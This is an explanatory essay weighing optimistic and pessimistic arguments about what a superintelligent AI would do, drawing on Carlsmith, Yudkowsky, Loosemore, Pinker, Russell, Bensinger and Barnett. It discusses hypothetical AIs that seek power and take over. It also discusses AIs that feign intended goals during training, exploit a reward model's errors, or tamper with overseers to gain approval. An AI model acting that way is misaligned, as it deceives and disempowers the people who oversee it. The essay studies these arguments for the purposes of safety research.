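# Optimistic conclusions drawn from what a sufficiently intelligent AI would do

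## What kind of argument reasons from what a sufficiently intelligent AI would do?

A limit argument about artificial intelligence infers what an AI would do from the premise that it is sufficiently intelligent. People mostly make such arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one to observe, so reasoning from its intelligence looks like a way to predict its behavior. Optimistic limit arguments conclude that humans will be safe or well treated, while pessimistic ones conclude that humans will be harmed or disempowered.

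Three optimistic arguments of this kind are common. The first responds to the worry that an AI told to end cancer will kill everyone who could get it, and says that an AI clever enough to do that would know what we meant. The second is that the AI would rather trade with humans than fight them. Matthew Barnett, in a comment under the forum post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, describes an agent choosing between trying to take over the world and working within a system of compromise, and argues that as takeover gets easier, its benefits relative to compromise can shrink too. The third is that a superintelligence would not bother to harm us, since a being that can mine asteroids has little use for the places where humans live.

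The best-known pessimistic limit argument is that energy, money and computers would help the AI get more of whatever it wants, so it would gather resources, including the ones humans depend on.

### The form of the argument

All four arguments have the same form:

1. The AI is able to know or do X.
2. Its goals give it a reason to do X (the motivation premise).
3. Its options, rivals and costs make X its best act (the situation premise).
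4. So it does X.

The usual wording contains line 1 and line 4 and nothing in between. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a guide from a careers charity, lists common objections to worrying about AI takeover, and one of them begins "A truly intelligent system would". Whoever talks this way gets the ability from "truly intelligent" and goes straight to "would". Here is what each argument needs in the gap:

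| Argument | Ability | Motivation premise | Situation premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would know what we meant | It can work out the intention behind a request | It wants to act on that intention | No other course open to it serves its goals better |
| It would rather trade | It can find and keep bargains with humans | Humans have something it wants | A bargain gets it more than force would |
| It would not bother to harm us | It can get what it needs elsewhere | Harming humans serves none of its final aims | Humans are neither in its way nor a threat to it |
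| It would gather resources | It can acquire them and see their uses | More resources would serve its goals | The gain exceeds the effort and the risk that someone stops it |

Careful writers state at least some of the premises this kind of argument needs. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, includes an explicit premise about motivation. It holds that agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans "if their objectives are problematic".

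Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk, describes arguments that go from what an AI could do to what will happen, without showing that the AI would choose to do it. He calls this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He then adds the missing step, in square brackets, to more serious arguments. One is that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity [and would decide to], so people should not build it. Another is that a powerful AI could develop medicines that save millions of lives [and would decide to], so people should build it. Yudkowsky objects to leaving the bracketed words unsupported, so anyone who can support them commits no fallacy.

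Yudkowsky found the same gap in a popular argument that safe AI is impossible because a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. Such an AI could do this, but it would need a motive to change its motives. Yudkowsky would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because someone who wants people to live does not want to become a murderer.

"Decide" covers both wanting an outcome and finding it worth the trouble, and chess shows why it helps to separate them. A brilliant player is better at losing on purpose than a beginner, since she can pick a mistake that looks honest, but her skill doesn't determine whether she will do it. If she is playing for a title, she doesn't want to lose. If she is playing a seven-year-old nephew who is close to giving up the game, she may well want to let him win. Even then she may decide against it, because he would notice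 and feel worse than after an honest defeat. In that last case she has a motive to lose but doesn't find it worth acting on. Similarly, if the sign on the score a chess program maximizes is reversed, the search that used to find the strongest moves will find the weakest.

The situation premise gets less attention than it should. In a later essay, part of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith lists what has to be true before an AI seeks power in the way people fear. The AI has to act on plans and care about outcomes over a long enough period for power to be useful, and its options and motivations together have to make seeking power the better choice overall. Carlsmith thinks writers often under-analyse this last condition, and admits leaving it too vague in earlier work.

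Carlsmith's illustration is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She gives herself an even chance of getting away with about 10 million dollars, after which she would have to live in another country under another name. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she dreads failure. Some invented numbers show how these combine. Score her present life at 0, the money and the life on the run at +40, failure at −60 on average, and the lying and stealing at −5. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth

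0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−60) − 5 = −15

and she stays at her desk. Raise the chance of success to 95% and it is worth

0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × (−60) − 5 = +30

and she steals. What she wants is the same in both cases. Note that greater skill at hacking might be exactly what raised her chances, so intelligence can affect the situation premise as well as the ability. But it does so through particulars (how good the company's security is, how hard the police would look), and someone making the argument has to supply them.

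### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This definition leaves out wisdom and kindness, and adding good aims to it would assume the motivation premise by definition. A superintelligence has far more of this skill than humans do in nearly every field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a stricter standard in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they have in mind an AI "smarter than humanity collectively", as Kraus reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

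A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose one final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. It would presumably want a way to reach the beach, but only so that it could count the sand. "Want" implies no feelings here. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the word to the chess engine Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning.

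A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers or users intended, but it need not bear anyone ill will. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022; "x-risk" means existential risk) describes an AI whose only goal is to maximize a company's revenue. It might make the company money for a while, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.

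The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Almost" allows for exceptions such as "I want to be an idiot!", an example Stuart Armstrong gives in *General purpose intelligence*. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes some of the confusion on this point to the name, because people who take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" can come to believe the much stronger claim that aligning an AI is extremely unlikely to work.

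Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources. Bostrom makes this claim for a wide range of final goals and situations, but not for all of them. It is meant for cases where the AI's final goals are unknown. When something is known about the AI, Bostrom suggests predicting its behaviour from the goal its designers succeeded in giving it or, if it is a digital copy of a human brain, from the motives of the original person.

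*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow splits instrumental convergence into two separate claims. The first is that power is useful to agents with many different goals, and the second is that superintelligent agents will pursue it. In the numbered form, the usefulness of power supports the motivation premise, but the situation premise still needs an argument.

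### Every AI, most AIs, and the ones people build

People who notice that an argument leaves out the AI's motive tend to ask next what an AI will want. The LessWrong wiki entry *Giant cheesecake fallacy* calls this a natural mistake, because it treats AIs as a single group with a shared character. The claim "A sufficiently intelligent AI would do X" has the same problem, since it could mean that every such AI would do X, that most would, or that the ones people actually build would. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

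The boldest version of the argument makes a claim about every sufficiently intelligent AI. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, from an online reference work on AI alignment, roughly estimates that if designing a mind involves a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2 to the power of a billion possible designs. A claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one design does X has that many chances to be true. This reasoning is cruder than it looks, because it also implies that some possible mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5, and Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* grants that such a mind might be weak, or unlikely ever to exist. Still, the count puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that every mind would do X.

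Whether a claim about "most" designs is true may depend on how we count them. We could count each possible design once, or give more weight to simple designs or to designs that a laboratory might plausibly stumble on.

Developers also don't choose AI designs at random. Nearly every possible arrangement of pixels is noise, yet image generators trained on photographs of faces produce faces. Grace observes that almost none of the results look blatantly wrong, let alone lack a nose, and suggests that an AI trained towards human-like goals might end up similarly close to them. This seems like a real problem for anyone who uses claims about most possible minds to predict what the next AI will be like, but it is far from a guarantee that training will produce the intended goals. Goals can't be checked at a glance the way a face can, and Grace acknowledges that the comparison could fail badly if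 training produces a system that pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others.

So a finding about most possible minds does not necessarily apply to the ones people build, or vice versa. A finding about every possible mind would apply to the ones people build, if anyone could establish it.

Some of the bleakest predictions are about what people build. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", which leaves open what other techniques might produce. One of the six premises in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is only that *some* misaligned systems of the relevant kind will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. That can be enough for a pessimist, at least where one system, or a few, could do the damage. An optimist who concludes that humans will be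 safe needs the stronger claim that every system capable of such damage will behave well, or that the well-behaved ones will be able to hold the rest in check.

### Decisions about building AI

If every sufficiently intelligent AI would treat humans well, developers could drop most of their safety work and concentrate on making their systems smarter, because any dangerous phase would end by itself. If every such AI would turn on humans, safety work would also be wasted, and the only protection would be not to build one. Arbital uses the orthogonality thesis to support a middle position, in which people can build a nice AI but can also botch the attempt, and a botched AI will not decide on its own to be nice. On that view, a great deal depends on how developers build the AI and how much time they have.

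People with influence over what happens still disagree about these questions. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to shut down all research that could result in superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are AI developers whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. The three reply that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with parables and analogies.

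Writing out the premises lets the two camps disagree about specific claims. In the 2021 report, Carlsmith assigned a rough probability to each of six premises and estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. A reader who finds either figure absurd can point to the premise they think is wrong, which isn't possible when an argument only asserts what "a truly intelligent system would" do.

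The premises also correspond to things developers can change. Carlsmith's later essay distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and what it stands to gain or lose by doing it. Carlsmith points out that societies use both against crime. They teach children that it is wrong, and they make it difficult and unlikely to succeed.

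## Would a smart AI understand what we meant, and would that make it safe?

In many stories about AI disaster, people ask a machine for one thing and get another. For example, they tell it to make humans happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Critics find these stories incoherent, because an AI able to do this to billions of unwilling people would surely know that people didn't mean this by happiness.

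### Too confused to be dangerous

Loosemore (2014) makes this criticism most thoroughly in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. One scenario he criticizes comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In it, a superintelligence whose goal is to maximize human happiness finds it easiest to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet we are supposed to call an AI that proposes it superintelligent.

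The strongest version of the argument is that an AI couldn't understand people well enough to take over the world while badly misunderstanding what they want. To take over, it would have to predict which engineer will notice something odd, what would persuade a general, and when a crowd will panic. Nearly all of these predictions depend on knowing what people enjoy, fear and refuse to put up with. An AI that confused human happiness with a dopamine drip would get many of them wrong, and someone would stop it long before it could put people in jars. So the confusion that was meant to make the AI dangerous would also keep it weak. Loosemore is in effect accusing pessimists of imagining an AI that understands us well enough to conquer us but not well enough to interpret a request.

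Loosemore also argues that an intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have blurry edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short when resources run out. If its programmers told it that the dopamine drip plan came from a mistake in its design, it would have to answer "I don't care" for the story to work. Loosemore calls this attitude the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and he thinks no coherent system could hold it while knowing so much about its own fallibility. He predicts that an AI with this flaw would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many loose constraints at once, as human brains do.

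The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a shorter version of the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He argues that the disaster scenarios are self-refuting because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker thinks the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build the intelligence and forget to add that ability.

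### Knowing a wish and having it as a goal

Loosemore and Pinker are probably right that an AI with a badly wrong idea of human happiness would be bad at dealing with humans, but an AI could put people on a dopamine drip even if it understood human happiness correctly.

Loosemore discusses an example that Yudkowsky used against the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Suppose programmers train a neural network to recognize smiling faces, then build a superintelligence whose goal is to get the highest possible score from that network. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that an AI powerful enough to do this would be smart enough to tell a smiley from a human face. It would be, but the network would still give the smiley a high score, and the AI's goal is a high score. Understanding the network's mistakes better would also make the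 AI better at exploiting them.

The argument about self-doubt has a similar problem. A reply to Loosemore in the forum thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* separates doubt about beliefs from doubt about goals. An AI can doubt every conclusion it reaches without treating its goal as something that might be false. If its goal is to make human brain chemistry match a sample, it can agree with its programmers that they chose the wrong goal without having made any mistake about how to match the sample.

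Some invented numbers show where understanding helps and where it doesn't. An AI is choosing between two ways of looking for a cancer cure. Plan A recruits volunteers and makes 70 units of progress. Plan B abducts test subjects and makes 90. People would rate plan A at +100 and plan B at −100. The AI scores each plan as

progress + *w* × (how people would rate it)

where *w* is the weight that its goal gives to people's wishes. If *w* is 0, plan B wins by 90 to 70, however accurately the AI predicts the ratings. If *w* is 1, plan A wins by 170 to −10. But an AI with *w* = 1 that wrongly expected people to rate both plans at +100 would score plan B at 190 and choose it. So a better understanding of people corrects mistakes about the ratings, which can matter a great deal, but it doesn't raise *w*. In the numbered form of a limit argument, Loosemore and Pinker support the line about ability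 and leave out the motivation premise.

Loosemore does propose a way to take people's wishes into account: programmers could add checking code that compares what the AI's motivation code does with what they said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this too, and worried that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI instructed to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. This seems like a fair objection, because a goal of getting as many yeses as possible gives the AI a reason to tamper with the people who answer, and a rule to ask first doesn't. But however intelligent the AI is, someone still has to build the rule into it instead of the goal.

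### Pinker and Russell

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, debated Pinker in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves the way we would wish. Under that definition there is nothing to worry about, but no one knows how to build such a machine. Pinker answered that an AI pursuing a single goal regardless of side effects is self-evidently unintelligent, and that even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine.

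Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. Any set of goals, once the designers have decided how to trade them off, amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether that ranking matches ours. Designers could list a thousand things people care about and still leave out the color of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, yet a lot of people would be upset if an AI turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell adds that a powerful optimizer tends to push whatever is missing from its list to an extreme, because doing so gets it a bit more of what is on the list.

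To rebut stories in which robots crave domination, Pinker's essay separates being smart from wanting something. That distinction also counts against his own argument, because a system could be smart enough to work out what a speaker means without having the goal of acting on it. Russell makes this point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that a program could find ways to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell thinks the program might understand those problems perfectly well, but if its goals leave them out, they are "none of its concern".

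Pinker's other premise, that nobody would hand over control without testing, may be the stronger one. It is a claim about engineers and doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. Russell doubts that testing can be relied on so heavily. Intel tested its Pentium chip extensively and still missed a bug in the circuit that divides numbers, and testing a superintelligence would mean simulating all the ways it could use the world. But Russell doesn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy us, partly because he expects early warnings that would lead people to fix the problem or restrict further development.

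### The outcome pump and the genie

The best-known illustration of how much a list of wishes can leave out is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, a tiny time machine that resets time unless the outcome its user specified occurs. The user can also set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If time resets 99% of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, then 1% of heads and 99% of tails are kept, so the user ends up with tails 99 times as often as heads.

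Suppose your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you can't go in after her because you use a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, so you show it a photo of her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. You could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a second-story window and break her neck. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and steers away from futures in which anyone presses it, but a future in which a flaming beam falls on you as you reach for the button meets that condition too.

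You wanted her alive, unburned and not traumatized, and ideally you wanted the family dog to survive too. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". This is a strong point about wishes that people have to spell out for a machine with no understanding. Loosemore's argument doesn't refute it, since nobody would expect the pump to know better. But because the pump lacks that understanding, the story can't show what would happen with a machine that has it.

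Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, took up that case in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In it, someone wishes for a superintelligence to fulfill their values, and the results are horrible. Bensinger's explanation is that the genie understood the wish but had a different goal. The argument he is answering overlooks this possibility. It concludes that the disaster couldn't have happened, because a superintelligence wouldn't be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody built it to hate the person who made the wish.

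The natural fix is to give the AI the goal of doing what we mean. Bensinger accepts that an AI with exactly this goal would be safe, but he thinks it would be hard to build. Programmers have to write the first version of the AI, which he calls the seed, and the seed doesn't yet understand people well enough to know what "do what we mean" means. They would have to specify meaning in code, which he suspects is at least as hard as specifying what we value.

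Telling the seed AI to adopt better values once it is smart enough has the same problem. The AI needs a test of which values are better, and its programmers have to write that test before they fully understand the question themselves. If they get it slightly wrong, the AI will keep applying the wrong test even after it understands what they should have written. It will know that they would be horrified, but its goal doesn't make their horror a reason to change.

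A superintelligence might know exactly how its builders should have made the seed AI it grew from, but they needed to know that before it existed. Similarly, a woman who becomes an authority on raising children can't go back and advise her own parents. The builders could ask the superintelligence for help with the next seed AI, provided they had some reason to trust the answer.

The timing argument assumes that programmers have to settle the AI's goal while it still understands very little. This was a reasonable assumption in 2013.

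### What language models changed

Developers of language models first train a model to predict huge amounts of human writing, which teaches it what people ordinarily mean, want and object to. They then train it to follow instructions and behave well. Even a model far too weak to take over anything can explain why blowing up a building is a bad way to get someone out of it. So developers don't have to define a good rescue in code. They can reward examples of good behavior, which the model can interpret using what it already knows.

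The judge can have this knowledge too. In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Stephen McAleese notes that researchers have built reward models, the networks that score an AI's answers during training, from pretrained language models. Such a reward model starts with far more knowledge of people than a network trained only on smiles.

In the post itself, Barnett (2023) argues that all this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He divides the older worry into two problems: specifying a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about maximizing that function. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well on the way to solving the first problem, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible verdict. He saw this as more than understanding, because an AI that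 merely understood our values might lie about them or keep quiet, whereas GPT-4 gave its verdicts openly and generally did what its users intended. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about maximizing human value.

Barnett quotes several older texts to show that MIRI had expected specification to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares found the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

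Yudkowsky responded that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what humans approve of. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because someone has to get all of it into the AI's preferences, a separate and much harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help if you could build the machine but shouldn't make you much more hopeful that you can. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the story of the mother was never about what an AI could understand.

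Barnett protested that he had explicitly disowned the view Yudkowsky was attacking. A commenter called gallabytes argued that everyone accepted that a superintelligence would understand us, and that the dispute was about how much AIs would understand before that point. There is some evidence that this earlier understanding surprised MIRI. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AIs to have such good language abilities so early. But he denies that either of them saw language understanding as a major part of the alignment problem, and the 2010 remark may only have meant that superintelligence would soon follow language understanding.

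MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, offers support to both sides. It warns that an AI smart enough to figure out its intended goals might still not pursue them. It compares such an AI to humans, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. So MIRI didn't invent the distinction between knowing and caring to explain away GPT-4. However, the agenda also calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's intentions in a form a machine can read, and treats learning them as an open problem. Barnett seems right that getting machines to grasp intentions has gone better than MIRI expected, at least for ordinary requests.

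Barnett's later restatement is easier to assess because it leaves the history aside. Many people around 2015 imagined an AI that would follow a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme. He observes that language models usually carry out instructions the way their users meant them. This is evidence about behavior as well as knowledge, so "it knows but doesn't care" doesn't fully answer him.

### Which goal training selects

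According to a summary that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate, human values may be complicated, but a program can now point to something close to them with a very short instruction to call GPT and ask what's good. One critic in the discussion answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is a short instruction too, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A defender replied that a stranger would lack context and couldn't keep up with the AI, while a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking. That deals with the stranger's limitations, but the AI still has to care about the answer. And if it searched as hard as it could for outcomes that the language model rates highly, it might find some that fool the model, as the smileys fooled the detector.

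Bensinger gives a reason to expect training to produce knowledge more reliably than good goals. He says reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. If faulty reasoning keeps an AI from understanding human psychology, it will probably also cause mistakes in economics and biochemistry, so practice on almost any hard problem will tend to correct the fault. But an AI can care less about human welfare without becoming worse at any of these subjects.

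Another commenter, 1a3orn, replied that developers can correct the model themselves by making half of the training examples about doing the right thing and penalizing bad conduct just as they penalize factual errors. A model that had learned only a crude version of a principle would run into cases where that version fails, and further training would refine it.

This is a good reply, but training can only reward or penalize what a model does, and different goals can produce the same behavior. Bensinger imagines an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and believes it will do best by giving its programmers what they want. It would get the same scores as an AI with the intended goal. To keep this up, it would have to know precisely what the programmers intended, so a better understanding of their wishes would make the problem harder to detect. This doesn't show that training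 often produces such an AI. 1a3orn thinks models acquire their "wants" from the behavior that developers reinforce, and if so, we would need some explanation of how a model acquired a hidden goal of calculating pi.

Another comment in the discussion is about simplicity. If training favors the simplest goal that earns good scores, what matters is how simple the intended goal is compared with its rivals, given everything the AI already knows. Suppose that for an AI that knows little about people, "do what users mean" takes 1,020 bits to describe and "do what gets approval" takes 1,015. For an AI that has read most of the internet, they take 20 and 15. If every extra bit halves the chance that training lands on a goal, the approval goal is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely in both cases. In this example, the AI's extra knowledge makes the intended goal much easier to describe but no more likely relative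 to the approval goal.

Real training doesn't follow a rule this neat, and the numbers could just as easily favor the intended goal. Developers can also make that goal more likely to be learned by looking for situations where pleasing a user differs from doing what the user meant. For example, when a user asks the model to check work that contains an embarrassing error, they can reward it for pointing out the error. But the people scoring the response have to notice the error too. Once a model's work is too difficult for them to check, they may end up rewarding whatever looks right to them.

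In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely. He thinks the motivations that matter most for this are the ones that lead an AI to reject opportunities to go rogue, and that developers have much more room for error with these than if they had to reproduce human values in full. A skeptic in the discussion doubted that models can learn the relevant concepts, such as corrigibility (roughly, letting people correct or stop you), from human writing, because humans don't have such values themselves. Someone else answered that people write about these ideas anyway, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of "make sure you keep doing what these people say".

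If an AI has the goal of doing what people mean, then Loosemore and Pinker are right that greater intelligence makes it safer, because it will misread them less often. Language models have made this goal much easier to aim for than it was in the situation Bensinger described, since developers can now refer to an understanding that the AI already has while it is still weak enough to correct. But an AI trained to seek approval, or one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, would understand us equally well. To find out which kind they have built, developers need evidence about whether it acts on its understanding of what people mean, including when it loses something by doing so.

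## Would it discover what is morally right and act on it?

An AI that doesn't care what people want could still care about what is right. This hope is more ambitious than the one about understanding our wishes, because it doesn't require developers to give the AI a good goal. On this view, an AI that started with a bad goal would think it over, see that it was bad and drop it.

The history of moral progress gives some reason for optimism. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), a mostly pessimistic paper, describes the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle, in which people at first cared about their families and tribes and later extended their concern to other nations and races. If reasoning drove this change, as it drives progress in mathematics, a much better reasoner should get further than we have. By the time an AI could threaten us, it might be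 too decent to do so.

The argument is a chain with five links:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Knowing them would motivate it to act on them.
4. This motive would win over its other goals.
5. The truths favour human survival.

Any one of these could fail even if the others hold. The usual example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. There may be no moral truths for it to find, or there may be some that it never reaches because it reasons from bad starting assumptions. It might know that killing people is wrong but not be motivated by that knowledge. It might feel some moral motivation but want paperclips more, like a person who believes she should give her money to charity but spends it on herself. Or morality might require replacing humans with happier beings, and the AI might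 do it.

So even someone who finds every link fairly plausible should be careful with the conclusion. If each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Yudkowsky's early version

Yudkowsky, whose views on superintelligence are now among the bleakest, believed this argument in his teens. He recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that when people told him intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He was sure that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

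By 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky thought he could show that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He retells the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect what we should do. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to agree on it and need something smarter to find it. In his view, anyone who objected that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was claiming either that this was right or that nothing was right, and in the second case had no grounds for objecting.

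Yudkowsky says he used to think of "should" as inherently motivating, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He had built link 3 into the meaning of the word without examining it.

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he describes wondering whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. One of them might be Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute. In an invented example, design A has a 90% chance of doing the right thing if there is one, and kills everyone if there isn't. Design B has an 85% chance of doing the right thing if there is one, and otherwise leaves people alone. A is better on the 1997 reasoning, which gives no weight to the case where nothing is right. But anyone who would still want to live in that case has a reason to prefer B. To build something like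 B, Yudkowsky had to ask how a programmer would write a fallback morality into an AI, and he could no longer rely on a mysterious essence of rightness.

He finally gave up the belief while writing a science fiction story about a device like the Outcome Pump. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he noticed that the device, natural selection and human intelligence all squeeze the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He pictured an AI that does this with a model linking actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. Its builders could choose any ranking, and the AI would steer towards the highest-ranked outcome. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

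A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind works by maximizing a function of this kind, and that there was no evidence that self-modifying minds end up working that way. This seems right. Yudkowsky describes one way of building a superintelligence that would never become moral, which is enough to refute the claim that every superintelligence would become moral but doesn't show what other designs would do.

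### Finding the moral truths

Many experts accept link 1. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, compared with 25.88% for anti-realism. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites both figures and adds that few philosophers today think moral truths exist but can't be known.

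Realists often argue that a want can be mistaken even when it rests on no false belief. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Offered a mild operation on Wednesday or an agonizing one on Tuesday, he picks Tuesday. He knows that it will hurt more, that he will be the one who feels it, and that "Tuesday" is just a label. Parfit still thinks the man is irrational. Some people conclude from this that a mind vastly smarter than ours would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, just as it would see that the day of the week can't make agony unimportant.

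Parfit's argument about the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is hard to extend to an AI that wants only paperclips. The man minds pain on the other six days, and on Tuesdays once they arrive, so we can ask him what justifies the exception, whereas an AI that has never wanted anything but paperclips isn't making one. The man also doesn't lack intelligence in Bostrom's sense of skill at prediction and planning. A smarter version of him could just get better at booking surgery for Tuesdays. If Parfit is right, the man shows that someone can plan well and still want irrational things, which is close to what the orthogonality thesis claims. The optimist also has to argue that, in practice, greater skill at planning would lead to better aims.

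One reason to expect an AI to discover what is morally right is that reasoning ability tends to carry over from one subject to another. An AI able to take over the world would need to know a great deal of mathematics, including truths that can't be established by observation, such as that there are infinitely many primes. If it can find those truths by reasoning, perhaps it can find moral ones too. But a false belief in mathematics eventually leads to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, whereas a thoroughly callous moral outlook may lead to neither.

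The blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers this question in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, not philosophy, yet people seem to know some philosophical truths, such as that the external world is real. This suggests that philosophical insight can be a side effect of general intelligence. But careful reasoning might only make beliefs more consistent, so a mind with the wrong starting points would stay wrong however long it thought. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but is unsure whether superintelligence would have this ability by default.

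Those are two different claims, and the argument depends on the one about what happens by default. Bentham's Bulldog also describes two plans for building such AIs, both of which involve deliberate work. In one, which they credit to Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligences with different rules for forming beliefs, see which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask the AI with the best rules the moral questions. Even this could fail if getting ethics right depends more on starting with the right intuitions than on good method.

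In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky raises a related worry about his younger self's view by asking where a mind that started with no idea of morality would get a procedure for discovering it. To decide to think about the question, it would need a method it trusted more than a Ouija board and a way to interpret the result. An AI that has learned from human writing is in a better position. Bentham's Bulldog points out that current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. But such an AI starts from our intuitions, so its agreement with us is only weak evidence that any sufficiently intelligent mind would agree.

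### Judging a goal by the goal

Even if the AI could find the moral truths, it would still have to examine its own goals and be willing to change them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that we should expect any AI clever enough to escape our control to do both.

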